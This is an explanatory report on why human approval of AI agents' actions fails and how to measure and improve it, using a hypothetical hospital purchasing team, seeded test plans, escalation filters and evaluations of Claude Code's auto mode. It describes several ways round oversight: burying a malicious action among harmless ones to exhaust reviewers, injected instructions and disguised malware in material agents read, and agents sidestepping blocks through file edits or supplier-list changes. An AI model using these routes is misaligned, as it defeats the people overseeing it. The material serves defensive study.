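Automation bias would cause misses even if mistakes were common, because it leads reviewers to defer to an answer based on its source. A buyer who accepts the agent's statement that two gloves have "equivalent specifications" without opening the specifications has left the important part of the review to the agent. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes a 2012 systematic review as concluding that clinicians defer to automated advice even when it is wrong.

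The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An approval system creates the same imbalance in effort if it requires a written explanation only for rejections.

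Warning reviewers does not reliably stop them from missing problems. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at the carmaker Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues had been told that the automatic checks were incomplete, but still missed most of the defects the checks did not catch.

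*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who have difficulty reviewing an agent's code sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. This shortcut is reasonable when the tests are good and independent, but not if the agent wrote them from the same misunderstanding of the task as the code.

### Too little time

Hurried reviewers probably miss more, but the evidence from agent users is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped them find defects, but fixing the defects they found also took time. The researchers did not set different time limits, which would have separated these two explanations.

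In interviews before the experiment, one user said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Salerno and colleagues also suggest that practitioners may approve repeatedly because of delivery pressure, or just to keep work moving. These reports make it plausible that deadlines reduce scrutiny, but they don't show by how much.

In 60 of the 695 cases analysed in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), people had no meaningful chance to stop an action before it took effect. Some agents acted too fast for anyone to react, and others never paused for approval, so a reviewer's attention and skill made no difference.

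For the hospital group, the shortage of time is a stronger argument than any of this evidence, because a buyer cannot do a 12-minute comparison in three minutes. Lijo's search curve implies that the buyer would find about half as many defects if she searched for the whole three minutes. Lost attention or misplaced trust could reduce that number further.

### Losing the skill to judge

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". Automating routine work leaves people to watch for unusual failures, which is the hardest part of the job, and takes away the practice they need to do it well. A buyer who used to order gloves herself would have learned from the allergy ward why it refused certain brands. After two years of approving an agent's orders, she may have forgotten the reason, and a buyer hired since the agent took over may never have known it.

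Skill seems to matter in overseeing agents. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

That shows what would be lost if skills faded, but not that they do fade. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI", though this is a self-report and not a measurement. In aviation, pilots sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills from fading, as The Straits Times notes.

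Mitchell and colleagues build a broader argument on Bainbridge's, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent. Because the agent produces more than she can follow, she falls back on quick judgements, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent. She also does less of the work herself, so she gets less practice at gathering evidence and weighing alternatives. When something unusual happens, she has to take over a task that she no longer follows closely or knows well. Novices are worse off because they may never acquire these skills.

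Approvals can also create a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, and may count an approval as a success. Tired reviewers approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so the next version of the system produces more of them. If the hospital group rewarded its agents for approved orders, the agents could end up writing shorter summaries that left out the glove material, even if no one intended it.

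*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its argument draws on research from other fields. The studies it cites on skill loss and reduced critical thinking are more about automation and AI use in general than about supervising agents. It presents the feedback loop as a possibility and calls for research on whether and where the damage occurs. Its best-supported claim is that supervision is hard work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Half said that agents reduced their workload and also that at least five of ten supervision activities were this demanding. But demanding work doesn't necessarily erode skill, and some of it might build it.

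Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users judge the documents a search engine returns, but with an agent they have to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn about them. Results from Dissanayake and colleagues partly support the objection. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions turned out. Practice with the software may explain part of the gain, but people still seem able to improve over an afternoon if they find out what they missed. Buyers can't improve this way if they never learn which of their approvals were mistaken.

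### Which of these problems more staff would solve

Hiring more reviewers would solve the shortage of time. With 20 reviewers instead of four, the hospital group could give every plan its 12 minutes, and each reviewer would read 20 plans in about four hours a day. Hiring would probably also help with fading attention if the group used the extra people to shorten each stretch of reviewing.

Adding reviewers would not make harmful plans more common. For each of the 20 reviewers, 99 plans in a hundred would still be fine, and a harmful one would appear about once a week, whereas each of the four buyers had seen one a day. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked: short bursts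 in which targets were frequent and people received feedback, though this also produced more false alarms.

Extra staff could do more good as independent second readers. If one buyer misses 30% of harmful plans and another misses 30% for unrelated reasons, only 9% will get past both, though this takes twice the reviewing time. Whether their reasons are unrelated depends on the defect. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and miss hard-to-see ones more consistently. A second buyer may well notice a quantity of 5,000 that should have been 500, but is less likely to catch a defect that the plan makes hard to see.

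Hiring would also do little about automation bias or lost skill. New buyers who only approve orders will not learn the work, and they will read the same agents' summaries as their colleagues. If a summary lists the new gloves' specifications as equivalent, a second buyer who trusts it will also approve the latex gloves.

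## How to tell whether approvals are real

The hospital group can calculate the buyers' approval rate from its records, but a careful team and a careless one can have the same rate. Suppose that 3% of plans are harmful (this and the other figures about the group are illustrative). A perfect reviewer, who rejects exactly those plans, approves 97%, and so does a reviewer who rejects 3% of plans at random without opening any.

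| Reviewer | Approval rate | Detection rate (harmful plans stopped) | False-alarm rate (harmless plans stopped) | Harmful plans approved, per 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 97% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 97% | 3% | 3% | 29 |

The approval rate depends mainly on how reviewers treat harmless plans, because nearly all plans are harmless. If a reviewer who caught every harmful plan began to miss half of them, her approval rate would rise by only 1.5 percentage points.

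Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, which leads Anthropic to suspect that many of them click through reflexively. Anthropic may be right, but its experiment with dangerous commands is much better evidence for this than the approval rate.

A lower approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. The paper reports approvals of safe and unsafe requests separately, because people can avoid unsafe approvals by rejecting everything. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 92% of the safe requests and 55% of the unsafe ones. At those rates, they would have approved about 91% of all requests if only 3% had been unsafe. That looks stricter than a 97% approval rate, even though they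 approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

### Better measures and how they mislead

Review time is more informative if the group compares it with the time a plan takes to read. A buyer who approves a 12-minute plan after 40 seconds has not read all of it, though she may not need to if she approves the same paper order every Monday. If the plan was open for 12 minutes, she may have read it or been doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex.

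Logging keystrokes or mouse movements would be a poor way to measure attention. In the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have stopped typing to read. Cursor speed did not distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements, heart measurements and breathing measurements did not do so reliably.

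The group could count the edits buyers make and the questions they ask. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing, and they would check whether reviewers ask more questions when more is at stake. The total is less informative, because people can ask questions and make edits without reviewing carefully. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if it consisted mostly of replies such as "yes" and "no". Similarly, a buyer can correct the delivery date on every plan without opening a specification. Buyers may also make fewer edits and ask fewer questions because the agents have improved.

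Another option is to have two buyers decide on the same plans separately. Their agreement can be high even if neither reads the plans, since two buyers who each reject 3% at random will agree on about 94% of them (0.97² + 0.03²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance, so these two buyers would score about zero. But two buyers who trust the same misleading summary can agree far more often than chance and still be wrong.

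Comparing the harmful plans that each buyer stopped is more useful. If one buyer stopped ten and her colleague independently stopped six of those ten, the colleague's detection rate is roughly 60%. This estimate will be too high if the two tend to miss the same defects.

Cancelled orders and returned deliveries reveal some mistaken approvals, but only those that somebody noticed, often weeks later. Some reversals are unrelated to the review, for example when a ward closes and no longer needs the goods. Mistaken rejections are even harder to find, because nobody carries out a rejected plan.

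To find the mistakes nobody noticed, someone has to reread past plans with enough time to judge them properly. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what this rereading finds with what reviewers catch under their normal load. If 3% of plans are harmful, the group would need to reread about 1,000 plans to find 30 harmful ones, which would take 200 hours at 12 minutes each.

A manager can also ask a buyer about what she has just approved. The answer should appear only in the underlying documents, such as what the gloves are made of, because otherwise she may repeat the agent's summary. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval screen and asked comprehension questions. With the version people understood least, they answered 57% of the questions correctly and approved 55% of unsafe requests. With the version they understood best, they answered 82% correctly and approved 24%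 of unsafe requests. The screens showed different information, so this doesn't prove that a buyer who answers well will catch more harmful plans.

Buyers' ratings of how thoroughly they checked may help a little. Sixteen participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed one hidden defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task they got right. The ratings were much less useful for comparing one person with another. Buyers would also have little reason to answer honestly if a low rating could count against them.

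### Building seeded test plans

None of these measures gives the detection rate directly, because the group doesn't know in advance which real plans are harmful. It can measure the rate by mixing *seeded test plans*, which are deliberately bad and cannot run, in with the real ones. Reviewing 30 seeded plans takes the buyers six hours.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses. The hospital group could take a harmless glove order, change the product to one that contains latex, and leave everything else the same. Before using this test, it should give the order to an experienced buyer from outside the team, with 12 minutes and the usual documents. If she can't find the defect, the group may need to give its buyers better information before it tests their attention.

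Seeds should vary in difficulty, because the score depends heavily on which defects they contain. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed the hidden defect 75% of the time in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The hospital group might write ten easy seeds (an order for 5,000 boxes instead of 500), ten moderate ones (an expired contract) and ten hard ones (latex mentioned only in the specification). It should keep the same mix each month, or the score could rise just because the seeds became easier.

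Approving a seed must not place an order, just as approving the swapped prompt in Anthropic's experiment ran nothing dangerous. If the hospital group has to send seeds through its real purchasing system, it should block the orders in two separate ways. For example, the system could refuse any order with a hidden marker, and the supplier's record could lack a working address for orders.

The group should try this first on a copy of the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test of an approval step becomes an incident if it changes live systems. It also advises checking that a rejection blocks every way the action could run, and that a modified action needs fresh approval. The purchasing system should tell the buyer that a plan was a test as soon as she decides on it, so that she doesn't spend time on a problem that doesn't exist.

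Buyers should know that seeds exist, roughly how often they appear and how the group will use the results, but not which plans are seeds. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If buyers lost a bonus for missing seeds, they would have a reason to learn to spot seeds and warn each other. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed seed with a break, a change of task or retraining.

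### What 30 seeds can and cannot show

Suppose that the group seeds two plans a day for 15 working days, which makes 30, and the buyers stop 24 of them, or 80%. The buyers' true detection rate could be higher or lower, because luck has a large effect on so small a sample. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

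Here p is the share of seeds stopped (0.8), n is the number of seeds (30), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 63% to 90%.

This rules out the worst case, in which buyers reject 3% of plans at random, because they would then stop only about one seed in 30. A true detection rate as low as 50% is also very unlikely, so the buyers must be examining many of the plans.

But the group can't tell whether its buyers meet a target of, say, 85%, or rank the four of them, because each saw only seven or eight seeds. A buyer who stopped six out of eight could have a true rate anywhere from 41% to 93%. If the buyers stop 27 out of 30 the next month, the improvement could easily be luck. Even if they stopped all 30, their true rate could be as low as 89%. To measure a rate of around 80% to within about five percentage points, the group would need about 250 seeds, which would take about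 six months at two a day.

The average may also hide a serious weakness. The buyers could reach 24 by stopping all ten easy seeds, nine of the moderate ones and five of the hard ones. They would then miss half of the seeds that most resemble the latex gloves.

Buyers can also score well by stopping anything slightly unusual, so the group should have someone check the real plans that the buyers stopped and report the false-alarm rate next to the seed score. Buyers who grow less suspicious raise fewer false alarms but also stop fewer harmful plans, so a falling false-alarm rate is not necessarily an improvement.

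### Results from airport screening

Airports have used seeds for years. In a system called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. Many countries require airports to use it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before resuming work.

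In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80% to 90%. But when 51 of the airport's screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, and some were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

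Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more projected threats also do better on a certification test. The hospital group can reduce this problem by having its agents write the text of each seed in their usual format, and by asking buyers afterwards whether anything showed that it was planted.

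*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that nearly 14% of airports sent no threat projection results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in the 2013 fiscal year. At some airports, new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, and staff had switched the images off for long periods. The hospital group should check each week that its seeds reached the buyers.

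TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA officials thought local staff had struggled to keep their tests secret. One small airport had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed over the next six months, after TSA discussed the results with the airports. Secrets will be even harder to keep in a purchasing office with four buyers, so the seeds should be written by someone outside the office who isn't responsible for the buyers' scores.

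### How seeds affect attention

Two seeds a day take 24 minutes to review and use up two of the 80 careful reviews in the group's daily budget. If 3% of the other 78 plans are harmful, adding the seeds means that more than 5% of the plans the buyers see are bad. Since people miss more problems when problems are rare, the seeds may make the buyers more attentive.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) supports this, at least for simple visual searches. Students looked for a target letter, T or O, among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding test displays that always contained a target raised detection in the other displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no noticeable increase in false alarms. Students who never learned which displays were tests also improved, but only at finding the letter that appeared in most of the tests. Becker and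 colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss.

Students did not get better at finding a letter that never appeared in the test displays. Eye tracking suggested this was because they tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the tests. If the hospital group seeds only wrong quantities, its buyers may get better at checking quantities but no better at noticing latex.

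Test displays made up a quarter of what the students saw in the part of the experiment that included them, but the hospital group would seed two test plans in 80, so any benefit may be much smaller. The evidence from real screening is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted threat projection detected more threats than airports that had not. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each case.

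If seeds improve attention, the score measures how buyers perform while seeding continues, and they may catch fewer harmful plans once it stops. A few seeds every week are therefore better than a large batch once a year.

### Warning signs

Most of these signs have an innocent explanation, so the group should make a further check before it blames a buyer.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | Next check |
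|---|---|---|
| Buyers approve plans much faster than anyone can read them | They are skimming, or the plans are routine | Ask about a detail that appears only in the documents |
| Long and short plans take the same time to review | Buyers read only the summary | Seed a defect deep in a long plan |
| Rejections fall as the number of plans grows | The agents have improved, or the buyers are overloaded | Reread a random sample with enough time |
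| Two buyers approve the same harmful plan | They trusted the same summary, or the defect is hard to see | Have a third buyer review it without the summary |
| Buyers stop most seeds, but wards keep reporting bad orders | Buyers recognise the seeds, or the seeds contain the wrong defects | Have an outsider write new seeds based on the reported orders |
| Buyers stop most seeds and many harmless plans | They are rejecting anything unusual | Check the plans they stopped and calculate the false-alarm rate |

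## Choosing which plans a person sees

Suppose that in tests with seeded plans, the hospital group's buyers stop 15% of harmful plans when they spend 3 minutes on each plan and 70% when they spend 12 (illustrative figures again). At 12 minutes each, they can read only 80 of the day's 400 plans, so the group needs a *filter*, a rule or model that decides which plans go to a person and which run without review. Sending a plan from the filter to a buyer is called *escalation*.

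### Scoring plans and setting a threshold

A filter starts by estimating how much harm a plan might do. Severity is the harm a mistake would do if nobody corrected it. Reversibility reduces that harm, since an order the supplier will cancel free of charge until noon tomorrow is less dangerous than one that leaves the warehouse in an hour. Novelty makes a mistake more likely, or at least harder to rule out, because the agent's first order from a supplier can't be compared with earlier ones. Uncertainty has a similar effect. If the glove specification is missing, the plan may be harmless or very harmful, and a buyer can phone the supplier to find out.

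The filter should take these facts from the product catalogue and the purchasing records, not from the agent's summary. Otherwise an agent can lower its own plan's score by calling two gloves "equivalent".

The group then has to put a cost on each kind of mistake. A miss costs whatever damage the harmful plan does. A false alarm, here a harmless plan sent to a buyer, costs her time and delays the order. Escalating a plan is worthwhile if

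p × d × M > c

where p is the chance that the plan is harmful, M is the cost if a harmful plan runs, d is the detection rate of a careful review, and c is the cost of the review. A 12-minute review costs about $9.50 in wages. If the delay costs another $4.50, c is $14. With d at 0.7, the group should escalate any plan whose expected loss, p × M, is above $20.

When a defect could do a lot of harm, even a small chance of one justifies review. If the wrong gloves could cost $20,000, a buyer should see the order whenever the chance of a defect is above one in a thousand. If a wrong delivery of printer paper costs $50, she should see it only when the chance is above 40%. The detection rate matters too, because a buyer who could not recognise a defect gains nothing by looking for it. Even a very risky plan can therefore be a poor use of her time, and it should go instead to someone who would recognise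 the defect, such as a nurse on the allergy ward.

If 150 plans a day pass the threshold and the buyers have time for only 64, the group has to raise it, perhaps to $80. The group should also compare plans by how much a review saves per minute, because one 40-minute review uses the time of more than three 12-minute ones. At the $80 threshold, the next plan in line goes unreviewed, although reviewing it would save about $56 (0.7 × $80) in 12 minutes. That is $280 an hour, about six times a buyer's wage, so the group should hire another buyer.

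Nobody can put an exact number on the harm of an allergic reaction, or estimate a one-in-a-thousand risk from a few weeks of orders. The group can avoid some false precision by escalating every plan that changes a product used on the allergy ward, whatever its score. It should keep the list of exceptions short, because each one leaves fewer reviews for other plans.

### How much a filter helps

Suppose that 8 of the day's 400 plans are harmful. The table compares what the buyers would stop, on average, under different arrangements.

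| Arrangement | Plans read | Minutes per plan | Harmful plans stopped | Harmful plans let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 400 | 3 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Read a random 80 carefully | 80 | 12 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Filter escalates 64, plus 16 random checks | 80 | 12 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Read everything carefully, with 20 reviewers | 400 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

If the buyers read a random 80 of the 400 plans, each harmful plan has a one-in-five chance of being read and, if read, a 70% chance of being stopped. They catch only 14% of harmful plans in 960 minutes, while skimming all 400 catches only 15% in 1,200 minutes.

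In the third arrangement, the 64 escalated plans include 7 of the 8 harmful ones, and the buyers stop 70% of those 7. Only 0.7 more harmful plans get through each day than if a team five times as large read every plan.

Expecting a new filter to find seven of the eight harmful plans is optimistic, but a much worse filter would still help. If it found only two, the buyers would stop about 1.6 harmful plans a day, which is more than they stop by skimming.

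The comparison depends more on what share of harmful plans the buyers catch when they skim. At the rates from Lijo's search curve, 45% for skimming and 91% for reading, skimming every plan would stop 3.6 harmful plans a day, while reading a random 80 would stop only 1.5. The filter would still do best, stopping about 6.4, but the group should measure both detection rates before concluding that skimming is useless.

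A filter may also improve the reviews. About one in 11 of the plans that reach the buyers is now harmful, instead of one in 50. Because harmful plans are less rare, the buyers might stop more than 70% of them.

### Checking what the filter lets through

The filter passes 336 plans, including one harmful one. The buyers check 16 of them, so they have a 1-in-21 chance of reading the harmful plan. If the filter misses the same kind of plan every working day, such as a glove order with latex in the specification, the buyers will read one about once in 21 working days and stop one about once in 30. Random checks can therefore measure how well the filter works, but they can't replace it.

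These checks are also a slow way to measure how many harmful plans the filter passes. Suppose the buyers check 320 passed plans over 20 working days and find nothing wrong. If the filter were passing four or five harmful plans a day, the buyers would still have about a 5% chance of finding none, because they miss 30% of the harmful plans they read.

The group can learn more from the same effort if most of the plans it checks scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common, and the rest come from everywhere else. To correct for the uneven sampling, it weights each harmful plan it finds by one divided by that plan's chance of selection, so a plan with a 1-in-10 chance counts as ten. Every kind of plan should have some chance of selection, because the group can't learn about the filter's mistakes on kinds of plans it never checks.

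The group can get a faster answer by running test plans with seeded defects through the filter. It only needs to know which plans the filter would escalate, so it can test 250 in an afternoon without taking any of the buyers' time. But staff can only seed defects they have thought of, and random checks may find others.

The buyers should not know which plans came from the random sample. If they knew that the filter had already passed a plan, they might skim it. If skimming lowered their detection rate to 15%, they would stop the missed kind of plan about once in 140 working days instead of once in 30.

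### When more escalation makes review worse

These calculations fix the number of careful reviews in advance. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, modelled a filter that can exceed the reviewer's limit in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is her capacity. Up to C reviews, she stops every dangerous action she sees. Each further review lowers her reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she reaches the floor at her 65th review.

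Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, and labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 unacceptable. Many of the actions were deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Fixed rules rated the risk of the clear cases, and a language model rated the rest. Any action that scored at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
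|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An escalation rate below the best one lets too many dangerous actions run without review, while a higher rate tires the reviewer, so she approves more of the dangerous actions she sees.

The reviewer's fatigue is simulated, and Turan says a study of real people would have to confirm the result. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions, two-thirds of which were dangerous, so escalating most of them made sense. Only 2% of the hospital group's plans are harmful, so its best escalation rate would be far lower.

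The model is more useful as a warning about thresholds that ignore workload. Turan treated letting an unacceptable action run as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so even a 2% chance that an action was unacceptable justified an interruption. The scoring model could rarely be 98% sure that a hard case was acceptable, so before accounting for fatigue, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. Once the reviewer could tire, escalating everything let through more danger than a more selective policy did.

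An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a filter that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A filter that escalated 26% blocked the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. The hospital group could have the same problem without an attacker if a stock count produced 200 small orders in one morning.

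Choosing a threshold also requires agreement about what counts as risky. Turan had language models label the 125 actions while playing three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.52. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Personas with different attitudes to risk were likely to disagree, so the kappa is weak evidence of how well people would agree. The hospital group could measure this by having its buyers all label the same 50 plans before it sets a threshold.

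### Learning to defer

Turan presents the model as an application of existing ideas, mainly from a branch of machine learning called *learning to defer*. Researchers in this field train a system to decide some cases itself and leave others to a person. Ideally, the system defers when the person is likely to do better, not whenever a case is hard, because deferring a case that neither can judge wastes the person's time.

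Most of these methods assume that the person is equally accurate all day. DeCCaF, a 2024 method by Alves, Leitão and colleagues, accounts for the fact that some mistakes are worse than others and that each expert can take only so many cases, but according to Turan it treats each expert's error rate as fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang and Rosewarne, 2026) describes FALCON, which also accounts for how much work the person has already done. It learns when to defer to a person, within a limit on how often it may do so. On several datasets it consistently outperformed earlier methods, including with experts whose fatigue patterns were not in its training data. The fatigue followed assumed curves, as in Turan's model, though FALCON's curves draw on psychological research.

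Training a system like this takes records of many past cases that show whether the person and the machine were right. The hospital group has few such records for harmful plans. It could still apply the principle by raising the threshold late in the afternoon, or by holding borderline plans until the next morning if they can wait.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The hospital group could write its filter as rules, but rules cover only the situations their authors foresaw. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March, uses a language model to judge the cases that rules don't cover.

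File reads and searches go ahead without being checked, and so do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage decides to block, a second stage reasons through the same case and makes the final decision.

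The second stage removes most of the false alarms but increases misses. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together would have blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. With so few cases, the Wilson interval for the 17% is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

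The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. It left out the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Including both made the classifier worse at catching agents that had exceeded their authority. This supports keeping the purchasing agents' summaries out of the hospital group's filter.

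Anthropic later tested the classifier with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks it had kept secret. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the secret set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. The company warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

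When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This keeps interruptions rare, but it brings in a person only after the classifier has blocked something, so it cannot reveal actions the classifier wrongly allowed. The hospital group's 16 random checks are meant to find those.

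Retrying also gives a harmful action more chances to get through. If each of three attempts had an independent 7% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed about 20% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, but the added risk is a good reason to limit retries.

### Objections to Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

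But users chose their own mode, and the flagging could produce a gap. If each mode had six sessions with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. An experiment could settle the question by assigning users to a mode at random and checking all their sessions, flagged or not.

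Anthropic is assessing its own product, but outside firms wrote many of the attacks and kept some of them secret. That makes the tests harder to game, though Anthropic still commissioned them and published the results. The most striking result is also weak evidence of how well the filter works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, and none succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. With no permission checks, the average success rate against those models was still only 0.09%.

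A filter can also miss the same problems as the people or agents it checks. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the commands that auto mode missed tended to get past people too. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, and the agent had probably misread the request in the same way. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A purchasing filter would be more useful if it could use facts the agent had overlooked, such as a list of wards that refuse latex.

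Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in that experiment. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many dangerous commands agents attempt. The testers let through 86%, about eight times as many, so auto mode would lose its advantage only if it led agents to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, a far smaller increase, although pull requests are a poor guide to the number of dangerous commands.

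The remaining 11% matters more if attackers can learn what gets through. Willison imagines a software package with instructions to download some model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the tool is malware that steals the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious damage. This would make a miss less harmful, though no less likely. The hospital group could do the same by giving its purchasing agents a daily spending limit, which would hold even when the filter failed.

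### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first outside test, which gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, much worse than Anthropic's figure of 17%. The researchers do not regard the two results as contradictory, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. They also ran the test in April, before the improvements Anthropic announced in August.

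Part of the problem was that the classifier did not check 37% of the 253 actions that changed something. These were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows automatically. When an agent lacked the usual command for deleting something, it often edited a file to get the same result. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The hospital group could create a similar gap by filtering orders but not changes to its list of preferred suppliers. An agent could add a new supplier to the list, and its later orders from that supplier would look routine.

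*Shall We Approve?* tested auto mode in October 2026, using a different language model as the classifier in place of Anthropic's. Of 682 tasks from a benchmark of risky coding requests, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. Of 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. The comparisons are approximate because the runs without approval used different agent software. They also do not show how the classifier performs with Anthropic's model.

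A stricter filter would not have solved the problem, because each of the 102 tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. A stricter model that judged only the text of the session reduced harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because it could not tell them from the harmful tasks. Similarly, a purchasing filter that reads only the order could not distinguish two gloves that differ only in their specifications, so it would have to escalate both or neither.

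### The Swedish breast-screening trial

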